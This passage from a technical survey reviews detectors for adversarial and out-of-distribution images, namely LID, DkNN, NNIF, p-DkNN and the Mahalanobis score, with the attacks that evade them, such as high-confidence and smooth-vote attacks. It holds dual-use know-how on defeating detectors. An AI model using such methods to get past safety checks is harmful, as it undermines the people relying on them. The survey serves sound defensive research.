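Athalye and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to changes in the image's nearest neighbours. The attack follows the gradient of the LID penalty, which describes how the score would change if the image kept its current neighbours. As the image moves, its nearest neighbours change, and the best direction for the old neighbours may be wrong for the new ones. The search therefore ended with images that either did not fool the classifier or still set off the detector. Because the search was poor, its failure did not show that evasive images were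 rare.

They did not repair the search. They ran an oblivious attack with a higher attack confidence, so that the images landed well inside the wrong class. They tried this against Ma and colleagues' own detector, trained on Carlini-Wagner images, and against another that they trained on fast gradient images. Without changing any pixel value by more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 4 of the 255 steps in an image file, they reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of the clean ones. (Their summary table lists 5% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, with no explanation for the difference.)

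A simplified calculation at the softmax layer suggests why confidence mattered so much. A minibatch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, and the classifier is nearly certain about most of them. Consider three images with k = 20:

- A clean cat has ten other cats almost on top of it, say at a distance of 0.01, while images of other classes are about 1.41 away. Its 20 nearest neighbours include both groups, and its LID is about 0.4.
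- An attacked dog on the boundary, with probabilities of 50% for "dog" and 50% for "cat", is about 0.71 away from all the dogs and cats. If these distances vary only between 0.69 and 0.71, its LID is above 35.
- An attacked dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat lies among the cats, and its LID is again about 0.4.

On this account, the detector caught Carlini-Wagner images largely because the standard attack leaves them on the boundary. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues' detector also caught BIM-b, which runs well past the boundary, with an AUROC of 99.78%. Athalye and colleagues' images also had high confidence, but the changes to them were much smaller. BIM-b's changes had an average L2 length of 3.39 on CIFAR-10, while Athalye and colleagues' limit of 0.015 per value keeps the L2 length of a change to a CIFAR-10 image to at most 0.83.

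Athalye and colleagues questioned whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, but later papers still use LID. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it to language model prompts. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies it to speech and cites Ma and colleagues for the claim that adversarial examples have abnormally high LID.

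### Training on high-confidence attacks

An obvious response is to train the detector on high-confidence examples too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this with Ma and colleagues' networks and 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a separate detector for each attack and each confidence κ from 0 to 40, using examples made with exactly those settings, so the training conditions were about as favorable as possible.

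They also tried the elastic-net attack, with two rules for choosing the final image from the successful candidates. One picks the image with the smallest elastic-net distortion, which combines the L1 and L2 sizes of the change, and the other picks the image with the smallest L1 distortion. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the detectors caught. In the last column, the detector was trained on Carlini-Wagner examples at all five confidence settings together.

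| Confidence κ | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic-net, elastic-net rule | Elastic-net, L1 rule | Carlini-Wagner, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17 | 42.92 | 64.71 | 44.58 |
| 10 | 65.35 | 60.38 | 49.80 | 43.05 |
| 20 | 43.18 | 46.87 | 43.56 | 42.67 |
| 30 | 43.31 | 44.33 | 41.52 | 43.69 |
| 40 | 40.38 | 41.27 | 41.65 | 41.65 |

At κ = 0, the AUROC in the Carlini-Wagner column is 99.05%, which confirms Ma and colleagues' result. At κ = 20, the detection rate falls by half and the AUROC drops to 83.24%, even though the detector was trained on examples of exactly this kind. The AUROC is the more reliable measure here because Lu and colleagues reported detection rates without false-alarm rates. It is still well above chance, so LID values still help distinguish high-confidence adversarial images, but much less well.

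The elastic-net results are harder to explain by confidence. At κ = 0, these images should also lie close to the boundary, but the detector missed more than half of them under the elastic-net rule. It did better at κ = 10 and worse again at higher values. The attack's more concentrated changes may affect neighbourhoods in feature space differently, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

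They had expected mixed training to make the detector more robust, but it performed worse with five times as many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, detection worsened only at low confidences. For Carlini-Wagner images, it fell from 89.17% to 44.58% at κ = 0 but barely changed at κ = 20 and above. One possible reason is that a logistic regression has only one weight per layer. If low-confidence images have a distinctively high LID in the last layers and high-confidence images don't, no single set of weights will suit both.

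### Transfer attacks

Lu and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on Ma and colleagues' classifier. They again trained each detector on examples from the same attack at the same confidence, but those examples were made for the classifier the detector was protecting.

On MNIST, the detector caught 31.25% of the images produced by the elastic-net attack at κ = 40 under the elastic-net rule. The classifier labelled only 1.81% of the images correctly, so about 68% both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. For the Carlini-Wagner attack at the same confidence, the figure was about 61%.

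The raw detection rates on CIFAR-10 were even worse, at only 17.70% for the Carlini-Wagner images and 23.43% for the elastic-net images at κ = 40. But most of these images were not successful attacks. The classifier still labelled 84.45% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 69.29% of the elastic-net images correctly, and missing a harmless image matters little. Roughly three in five of the images that did fool the classifier escaped detection, which is much better than the raw rates imply but still poor for a detector trained on the attacker's exact settings.

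### Larger networks and finer measurements

Lorenz and colleagues re-ran the original LID detector on larger classifiers. Its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on wide residual networks was 91.2% on CIFAR-10, 56.3% on CIFAR-100 and 62.0% on ImageNet. Against DeepFool, which also stops near the boundary, the figures were 94.7%, 60.7% and 60.3%. Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the AUROC was at least 98% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

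The number of classes may explain part of this drop. A minibatch of 100 images contains about one image per CIFAR-100 class and none from most ImageNet classes. A clean image then has no tight group of images from its own class around it, so the contrast with an image on the boundary largely disappears.

Lorenz and colleagues thought the estimator discarded useful information by averaging. For example, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, and so do one neighbour at 0.375 and three at 4. Their detector, multiLID, keeps the logarithm for each neighbour separate, which gives 260 numbers per image for 13 layers and 20 neighbours. It passes these to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and can draw more complicated boundaries than logistic regression. MultiLID reached an AUROC of 100% for all six attacks on all three datasets. They did not claim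 to have solved the problem, because they had tested each attack separately with fixed settings and had not checked whether an attacker could disguise the images.

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, estimated local intrinsic dimensionality from gradients instead of activations. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the classifier's last layer. They expected the dimensionality of these gradients to be lower for adversarial images, because such images should lie in sharp, narrow dips of the loss that confine the gradients to fewer directions. Ma and colleagues had predicted the opposite for activations. The GradID detector caught between 92.7% and 100% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

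Two details of the method make those rates less impressive. The detector accepts values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 20%. It also computes each gradient using the image's true label, which a deployed detector would not have. Anyone who knew the true label could find every successful attack by comparing it with the classifier's prediction. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledged that they had focused on non-adaptive attacks and left stronger ones for future work.

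## Deep nearest-neighbour methods

The LID detector uses the distances to an image's neighbours, whereas DkNN, introduced in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), uses their labels instead. DkNN finds an image's nearest training images in every layer of the classifier and counts how many have a label that disagrees with the prediction. It needs only ordinary labelled images, not examples of attacks or OOD inputs.

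Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". The picture's pixels still resemble those of other dogs, but the output groups it with cats, so some layer in between must have moved it from one group to the other. Papernot and McDaniel therefore expected many of its neighbours in the early layers to have labels that differ from the final one. An ordinary picture of a dog should have mostly dogs as neighbours at every layer.

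### Counting disagreements

DkNN starts from a trained network and stores every layer's activations for every training image. For a new image x, it searches each layer for the k training images with the most similar activations. It measures similarity by the angle between activation vectors, ignoring their length. If Ω_λ is the list of the neighbours' labels in layer λ, the nonconformity of x with a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

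α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|.

To learn how many disagreements are normal, DkNN computes the same count for a calibration set of labelled images held out from training, using each image's true label. The p-value p_j(x) for label j is the share of calibration counts that are at least as large as α(x, j). DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

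For example, suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the calibration counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. A new image has 15 neighbours, 11 from class A and 4 from class B, so 4 neighbours disagree with A and 11 disagree with B. Three of the ten calibration counts are 4 or more, so A's p-value is 0.3. None is as high as 11, so B's p-value is 0. DkNN predicts A with a credibility of 0.3 and a confidence of 1.0.

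Suppose another image has three neighbours from each of five classes. Every label has at least 12 disagreements, so all the p-values are 0. Credibility is 0, but confidence is still 1.0 because every rival label also has a p-value of 0. Confidence is therefore of little use for finding abnormal inputs. Papernot and McDaniel found that it was high on most images and focused on credibility.

The DkNN experiments used a k of 75 and a calibration set of 750 images (850 for GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs with 43 classes). Although DkNN replaces the network's own prediction, accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

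### What the calibration guarantees

The p-values come from conformal prediction, which assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds, for example, when they all come independently from the same source. If the images are exchangeable, the new image's count for its true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, apart from ties, so that label's p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time. Credibility can't be lower than the true label's p-value, so a user who rejects every image with a credibility of 5% or less will reject at most 5% of normal images on average.

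Strictly, this holds only if the new image is included in its own ranking. The standard formula, given in *ConfHit* (2026), includes it by adding one to both the count and the total. In the example, the p-values become 4/11 and 1/11, so the credibility is 0.36 and the confidence is 0.91. DkNN omits this step, but with 750 calibration images the omission changes a p-value by less than 0.002.

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) pointed out that conformal p-values are valid only on average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce more false alarms than the stated rate, and the errors are correlated because all new images are compared with the same set. They derived stricter p-values that remain valid for the particular calibration set a user has.

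All of this limits false alarms on normal images but doesn't guarantee that the method will catch any particular share of abnormal ones. A digit classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a frog, and the photograph doesn't come from the same source as the calibration images, so its credibility won't necessarily be low. An attacker can search for an image with high credibility. Even the limit on false alarms no longer holds if the normal images change, for instance because a user switches cameras.

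### Papernot and McDaniel's tests

The OOD inputs for a network trained on MNIST were letters in computer fonts, from the NotMNIST collection, and digits rotated by 45 degrees. For a network trained on SVHN, they were CIFAR-10 photographs and rotated house numbers.

| OOD inputs | Mean DkNN credibility (%) | Mean softmax confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST letters (MNIST network) | 6 | 33 |
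| Rotated digits (MNIST network) | 9 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (SVHN network) | 15 | 52 |
| Rotated house numbers (SVHN network) | 18 | 33 |

Papernot and McDaniel concluded that credibility was better calibrated on OOD inputs than softmax confidence. But the two scores are on different scales. Softmax confidence was above 80% for almost all normal images, while credibility on normal SVHN images was spread over the whole range. A lower average credibility on OOD inputs therefore doesn't by itself mean that a credibility threshold would separate them from normal inputs better than a softmax threshold.

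They then attacked the networks without regard to DkNN. The table shows how often the network alone and DkNN still gave the correct label.

| Correct labels under attack (%) | MNIST, network | MNIST, DkNN | SVHN, network | SVHN, DkNN | Signs, network | Signs, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 | 9.3 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 4.7 | 80.5 | 3.0 | 74.5 |

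DkNN recovered most labels after the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, which stops at the decision boundary. Relatively few of those images' neighbours had the network's wrong label, so the original class could still be the most common among them. BIM was much harder to undo, and Papernot and McDaniel suspected that its images take on some real features of the wrong class.

DkNN gave most attacked images a credibility below 50%, while softmax often gave the wrong label more than 90% confidence after FGSM and BIM attacks. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the correct label. However, Papernot and McDaniel did not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

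Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an adaptive attack. For each image, they chose as a guide the image of another class with the most similar first-layer activations. They then altered the original, within an L∞ limit, to bring its first-layer activations as close as possible to the guide's, since later layers should then match too. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack fooled DkNN on 19.6% of MNIST images at a limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful images were ambiguous even to people, or that the attack had practically drawn the wrong digit into them. That is a fair objection to counting these images as failures, but it applies only to the images this attack found.

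### Sitawarin and Wagner's attack

An attacker needs only enough neighbours from the wrong class, so matching a single guide image is stricter than necessary. But the neighbour count gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the k nearest training images the same. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced this all-or-nothing count with a smooth one.

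They chose the 75 training images of a wrong class that were closest to the original in the first layer. Their attack then looked for a small change δ that minimises

Σ_i Σ_λ σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ),

where f_λ gives the activations of layer λ, the x_i are the chosen images, and η_λ approximates the distance within which a training image gets a vote. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−4u)) is a sigmoid, a step with rounded corners. An image exactly at the threshold contributes 0.5, one that is 0.5 too far away contributes 0.88, and one that is 0.5 inside contributes 0.12. The search can therefore tell which direction brings more of the chosen images within range, and it does this in all layers at once.

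Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack on MNIST, with the same network design and k = 75. In the table, the changes and credibilities of attacked images are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy (%) | Mean L2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83 | – | 0.66 |
| First-layer guide, L∞ limit 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote, L∞ limit 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
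| Smooth vote, small L2 change | 0.00 | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| First-layer guide, larger L2 budget | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote, larger L2 budget | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At the same L∞ limit, the guide attack left accuracy at 89%, while the smooth vote reduced it to 17%. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. Some of the L2 images were ambiguous to people (a few 4s had closed tops and could pass for 9s), but the L∞ attack usually spread changes over the picture without changing what it showed.

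Credibility still separated many attacked images from clean ones. With a threshold of 0.1, 28% of attacked images passed at an L∞ limit of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3. The same threshold reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner expected the trade-off to be worse on SVHN and the traffic signs, where more normal images have low credibility, but they considered credibility a more robust signal than softmax confidence.

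Their attack was designed to change the label without targeting high credibility, but a larger L2 budget still raised average credibility from 0.05 to 0.38. As with LID, attacked images are easiest to detect when the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) raised credibility further, to a mean of 0.46 with a mean L2 change of 3.0. They trained a small neural network to imitate the class proportions among an image's neighbours, then used its gradients in place of the missing ones. On another set of their images, with a smaller change, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% but also rejected 48% of clean images.

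The 2019 attack also had a weakness like the one Athalye and colleagues found in the attack on LID. It fixed the vote threshold and the chosen training images at the start, although an image's neighbours change as the attack alters it. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, updated both during the search and started some searches from images of other classes. They measured the improvement on a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that separates 3s from 5s with k = 1, where an exact method can find the smallest successful change. The smallest change averaged 2.48, compared with 3.43 for the old attack and 2.75 for the new one. DkNN and the other neighbour-based defences they tested could look falsely robust under weaker attacks, and none was more robust than a network trained on adversarial examples.

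### NNIF: helpful training images as neighbours

NNIF, the detector presented in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019), also searches for an input's nearest neighbours, but compares them with the training images that most support the input's predicted label.

An influence function estimates how the loss on an image x would change if training had given slightly more weight to a training image z:

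I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A training image is helpful if giving it more weight in training would lower the loss for the predicted label, and harmful if doing so would raise that loss. The most helpful training images tend to be among a normal image's nearest neighbours in feature space, but Cohen and colleagues found that they were often far from an attacked image.

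The detector selects the M most helpful and M most harmful training images, and records how far each lies from the input and where it ranks among the input's neighbours. A logistic regression uses these numbers to decide whether to flag the input. Unlike DkNN, NNIF therefore needs attacked images for training. It is also slow, because every new input requires an influence calculation for each training image. Cohen and colleagues tested it with only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images.

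On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 classifier, NNIF reached an AUROC of 99.50% against a seen Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 97.82% for LID, 96.88% for DkNN and 96.48% for the Mahalanobis detector. The differences were larger on CIFAR-100, where NNIF reached 96.51%, LID 67.83%, DkNN 93.77% and the Mahalanobis detector 74.43%. Most of NNIF's strength seems to come from the distances to helpful images in the last hidden layer, which on their own gave an AUROC of 99.79% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

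The DkNN in this comparison differs a good deal from the original. Cohen and colleagues fed its p-values to a logistic regression, and on CIFAR-10 they chose a k of 4,800 to 5,000, about the number of training images in a class. They also used only the last hidden layer, because the results with all layers were very poor. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether disagreement between layers reveals an attack.

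Using all layers helped NNIF detect attacks it was trained on but could make it worse at detecting others. When Cohen and colleagues trained it only on FGSM images, its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.98% with the last hidden layer to 84.44% with all layers. They did not test NNIF on OOD inputs.

For an adaptive test, they extended the Carlini-Wagner objective to

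‖x − x′‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + Σ_m ‖φ(x′) − φ(h_m)‖₁),

where ℓ pushes the image into the wrong class, φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and the h_m are the most helpful training images of the original, unattacked image. The table compares this attack with the ordinary one. Its last four columns give each detector's accuracy.

| Dataset and attack | Label changed (%) | DkNN (%) | LID (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | NNIF (%) |
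|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.46 | 93.45 | 91.43 | 90.70 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 86.31 | 90.99 | 89.74 | 92.29 | 90.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 98.90 | 87.42 | 61.37 | 64.16 | 85.42 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive | 99.10 | 94.16 | 66.05 | 51.98 | 91.15 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.69 | 91.03 | 87.91 | 93.24 | 94.65 |
| SVHN, adaptive | 45.96 | 65.59 | 70.21 | 77.23 | 75.21 |

Cohen and colleagues concluded that NNIF is robust to an attacker who knows about it, but their attack was too weak to support that. NNIF looks for training images that support the attacked image's new label, whereas the extra term in the attack's objective draws the attacked image towards images that supported the old one. If those images mostly belong to the original class, the term works against the attacker's main goal of changing the label, which would explain why so few labels changed on SVHN.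 The attack also covered only one layer and ignored the neighbour ranks, which have no gradient.

The CIFAR-100 results strongly suggest that the adaptive attack was too weak, because it raised NNIF's accuracy by nearly six points. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a good adaptive attack should never raise the detector's accuracy. On SVHN, NNIF's accuracy fell by 19 points. Cohen and colleagues suggested that this was because only the hardest images remained after so many attacks had failed, but a stronger attack might change more labels and also evade detection.

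### p-DkNN: tests on distances

DkNN's count can fail even without an attacker. If an image is far from all the training data but its nearest neighbours share a label, none of them disagrees and the image gets perfect credibility. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, demonstrated this with a small network trained on three round clusters of points. They set each method to accept 96.5% of normal points. DkNN then accepted every point in a new cluster far outside the original three, and 99.9% of the points in a new cluster between them.

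Papernot was one of the researchers behind p-DkNN, which they presented as a repair of DkNN's statistics. The new method uses distances as well as labels. In each layer, it finds the k nearest images in a separate validation set and groups their distances by class. It then applies these steps:

1. A Welch analysis of variance tests whether all the classes are equally far away on average. It allows the distances to vary more in some classes than in others.
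2. If the classes differ, t-tests compare them in pairs. Each tests whether one class is closer than another and also gives an effect size, the difference between the average distances divided by their spread.
3. After a correction for the number of tests, the method averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result. It does the same over the competing classes.
4. If the smallest final p-value is below the significance level, the method predicts the class with the largest effect size. Otherwise it abstains.

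The layers process the same image, so their p-values are not independent. Doubling the average gives a valid p-value however they depend on one another, but the result is conservative. If three layers test whether an image is closer to the cats than to the dogs and give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the average of 0.03 would be significant at 5%, but the doubled value of 0.06 is not.

A low p-value here means good evidence for a class, whereas in DkNN it means a lack of support. Good evidence that one class is closer than another still doesn't show that the image is close to either. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore added a check that uses the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest region without dents that contains all its validation points. The method abstains if the image lies too far outside. On the toy data, p-DkNN rejected every point in both new clusters, and the hull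 check accounted for all the rejections in the distant one. (Later OOD detectors dispense with the vote and simply use the distance to a near neighbour as the score.)

For the tests on image data, the thresholds were set so that softmax confidence, DkNN and p-DkNN accepted nearly the same share of normal images, about 96% for MNIST and 89% to 91% for the other datasets. This allows a fairer comparison than the average credibilities in the original DkNN tests. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that each method wrongly accepted. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

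| Training data | OOD images | Softmax (%) | DkNN (%) | p-DkNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 20.0 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 77.4 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8 | 44.1 | 16.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| SVHN | Traffic signs | 54.5 | 33.0 | 36.2 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
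| Traffic signs | SVHN | 21.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |

DkNN clearly beat softmax on FashionMNIST and SVHN but lost to it on MNIST and the traffic signs. Its losses included the NotMNIST letters, where credibility had looked much better. Most of p-DkNN's gains over DkNN were small, and it did slightly worse on SVHN. In a separate comparison on MNIST, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly better than p-DkNN at flagging OOD images, but it had the advantage of training on abnormal examples.

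The statistical caution also causes false rejections. Dziedzic and colleagues reported that a strict version of p-DkNN can reject 10% of normal MNIST digits, although the classifier gets about 99% of them right. They relaxed it by giving more weight to some layers, typically the later ones.

As an adaptive test, they used the guide-image attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried on DkNN. They found that the attack usually drew the wrong digit into the background of the image, where people could clearly see it in most cases. They also ran plain PGD against the classifier, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. Multiplying the share of attacked images that a method accepted by its error rate on those images gives the share that both passed and got a wrong label:

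| Accepted with a wrong label (%) | Guide attack, DkNN | Guide attack, p-DkNN | PGD, DkNN | PGD, p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 | 14 | 64 | 51 |
| FashionMNIST | 34 | 33 | 58 | 52 |
| SVHN | 43 | 40 | 92 | 90 |
| Traffic signs | 46 | 39 | 83 | 81 |

PGD succeeded more often than the guide attack on every dataset and against both methods, even though only the guide attack was designed to evade the detector. On SVHN, p-DkNN accepted 92.9% of the PGD images, compared with 90.0% of normal images. The guide attack's lower success rate is therefore poor evidence of robustness, especially as the attack did not target the t-tests or the hull check.

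## The Mahalanobis score

DkNN has to store the activations of every training image. Lee and colleagues stored only one average feature vector per class and one matrix describing how the features spread around those averages. Their detector uses an input's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the nearest class average relative to that spread. They built the detector for both OOD inputs and adversarial examples, and compared it with the strongest specialised methods they knew, ODIN for OOD inputs and LID for adversarial examples.

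### From softmax to Gaussian classes

Suppose that the feature vectors f of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c, and that all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The density of class c at f is then proportional to

exp(−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms: −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f, μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f and −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class by multiplying its density by β_c, the share of inputs that belong to it, and dividing by the sum of these products over all classes. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels. The result is a softmax classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and bias −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c for class c.

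Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues reasoned in reverse that, since the network ends in a softmax, its features might be Gaussian. They were careful to write "might", and a softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features, because other distributions can lead to the same softmax.

They estimated μ_c by averaging the last-hidden-layer features of the training images in class c. To estimate Σ, they subtracted each image's class mean from its features and pooled the deviations from all the classes. The score of an input x with features f(x) is

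M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. A low score suggests an abnormal input.

For a class centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the horizontal axis, 0.25 along the vertical axis and no correlation between them, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the centre is a²/4 + b²/0.25. The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4. The point (0, 2) is half as far from the centre in Euclidean terms, but its squared distance is 16. It lies four standard deviations from the centre because the class varies little along the vertical axis, while (4, 0) lies two standard deviations away.

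Adding a second class shows that, when the first term cancels, the softmax can stay the same even as a point moves away from both classes. Suppose the second class has mean (4, 0) and the same variances, and both classes are equally common. The point (−4, 0) has squared distances of 4 and 16 from the two classes, so the softmax gives the nearer one 1/(1 + exp(−6)), or 99.8%. Moving the point to (−4, 10) adds 400 to both squared distances. Their difference is unchanged, so the softmax still gives 99.8%, but the squared Mahalanobis distance has gone from 4 to 404.

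### Nudged inputs, several layers and a regression

The full detector adds two techniques to this score. One is input pre-processing, which Lee and colleagues adapted from ODIN. It shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇M(x)).

This is an FGSM step used to make the image look more normal. To a first approximation, it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, so it helps only if normal images gain more than abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues found that it often improved the separation between the two, but they did not explain why.

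The other technique is to score several layers. In some tests, including those on DeepFool images, earlier layers separated normal and abnormal inputs better than the last one did. Lee and colleagues took features from the end of each block of the network and averaged every channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel. They fitted class means and a shared covariance for each of these layers. The detector then works as follows:

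1. In layer ℓ, it finds the class whose mean is closest to the input.
2. It nudges the pixels to bring the input closer to that class.
3. It runs the nudged image through the network again and records the layer's score, M_ℓ.
4. After doing this for every layer, it adds up the scores with weights α_ℓ.

A logistic regression supplies the weights, as in the LID detector. Lee and colleagues expected it to give almost no weight to layers that didn't help. But the regression is fitted using abnormal examples that the user provides, so both the weights and ε depend on the choice of examples.

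### Results on out-of-distribution inputs

Lee and colleagues tuned the detector for an OOD test on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD collection as the test images. They measured how much each technique contributed using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs.

| Detector | Detected at 5% false alarms (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
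| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with pre-processing | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The distance alone beats softmax confidence but falls well short of ODIN. Adding either technique is enough to beat ODIN, and adding both misses fewer than 4% of the house numbers. The distance alone has no settings to tune, while every version that beats ODIN used sample house numbers to choose ε, the layer weights or both. ODIN was also tuned on sample house numbers. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement over the distance alone comes from the techniques and how much comes from tuning on examples of the inputs to be detected.

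The full detector, tuned this way, beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, with an AUROC of at least 97.2% on each. The table shows the ResNet results. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Training data | OOD data | Softmax, detected (%) | ODIN, detected (%) | Mahalanobis, detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
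| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 98.4 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 79.0 | 82.1 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 74.3 | 77.3 | 99.9 |

The largest gains were on CIFAR-100, where the detection rate for scenes rose from 45.6% to 90.9%. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM images instead of OOD images, nearly all of these rates fell.

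The supplement also reports results for LID on OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis detector did better than LID on every pair of datasets. This comparison appears only in bar charts.

### Results on attacks

For the attack tests, Lee and colleagues tuned the detectors on 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. As in the work on KD+BU and LID, they counted images with added random noise as normal. The density-based method they compared against combined kernel density with softmax confidence, instead of the dropout uncertainty used in KD+BU.

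When tuned on the attack they then had to detect, LID and the Mahalanobis detector both had an AUROC above 90% on FGSM and BIM with every network and dataset. They differed more when tuned and tested on DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner attacks, as the table shows.

| Network and data | DeepFool, LID (AUROC, %) | DeepFool, Mahalanobis (AUROC, %) | Carlini-Wagner, LID (AUROC, %) | Carlini-Wagner, Mahalanobis (AUROC, %) |
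|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.14 | 83.41 | 80.05 | 87.31 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.17 | 77.57 | 73.37 | 87.05 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 91.79 | 95.10 | 94.70 | 97.03 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.51 | 91.57 | 82.23 | 95.84 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.95 | 85.26 | 78.67 | 91.77 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 92.40 | 95.73 | 88.24 | 92.15 |

The Mahalanobis detector outperformed LID in 23 of 24 comparisons across the four attacks. The exception was DeepFool with DenseNet and CIFAR-10, and LID came within 0.01 points on BIM with ResNet and CIFAR-100. The density-based detector was much weaker, with an AUROC between 56% and 86% on Carlini-Wagner images.

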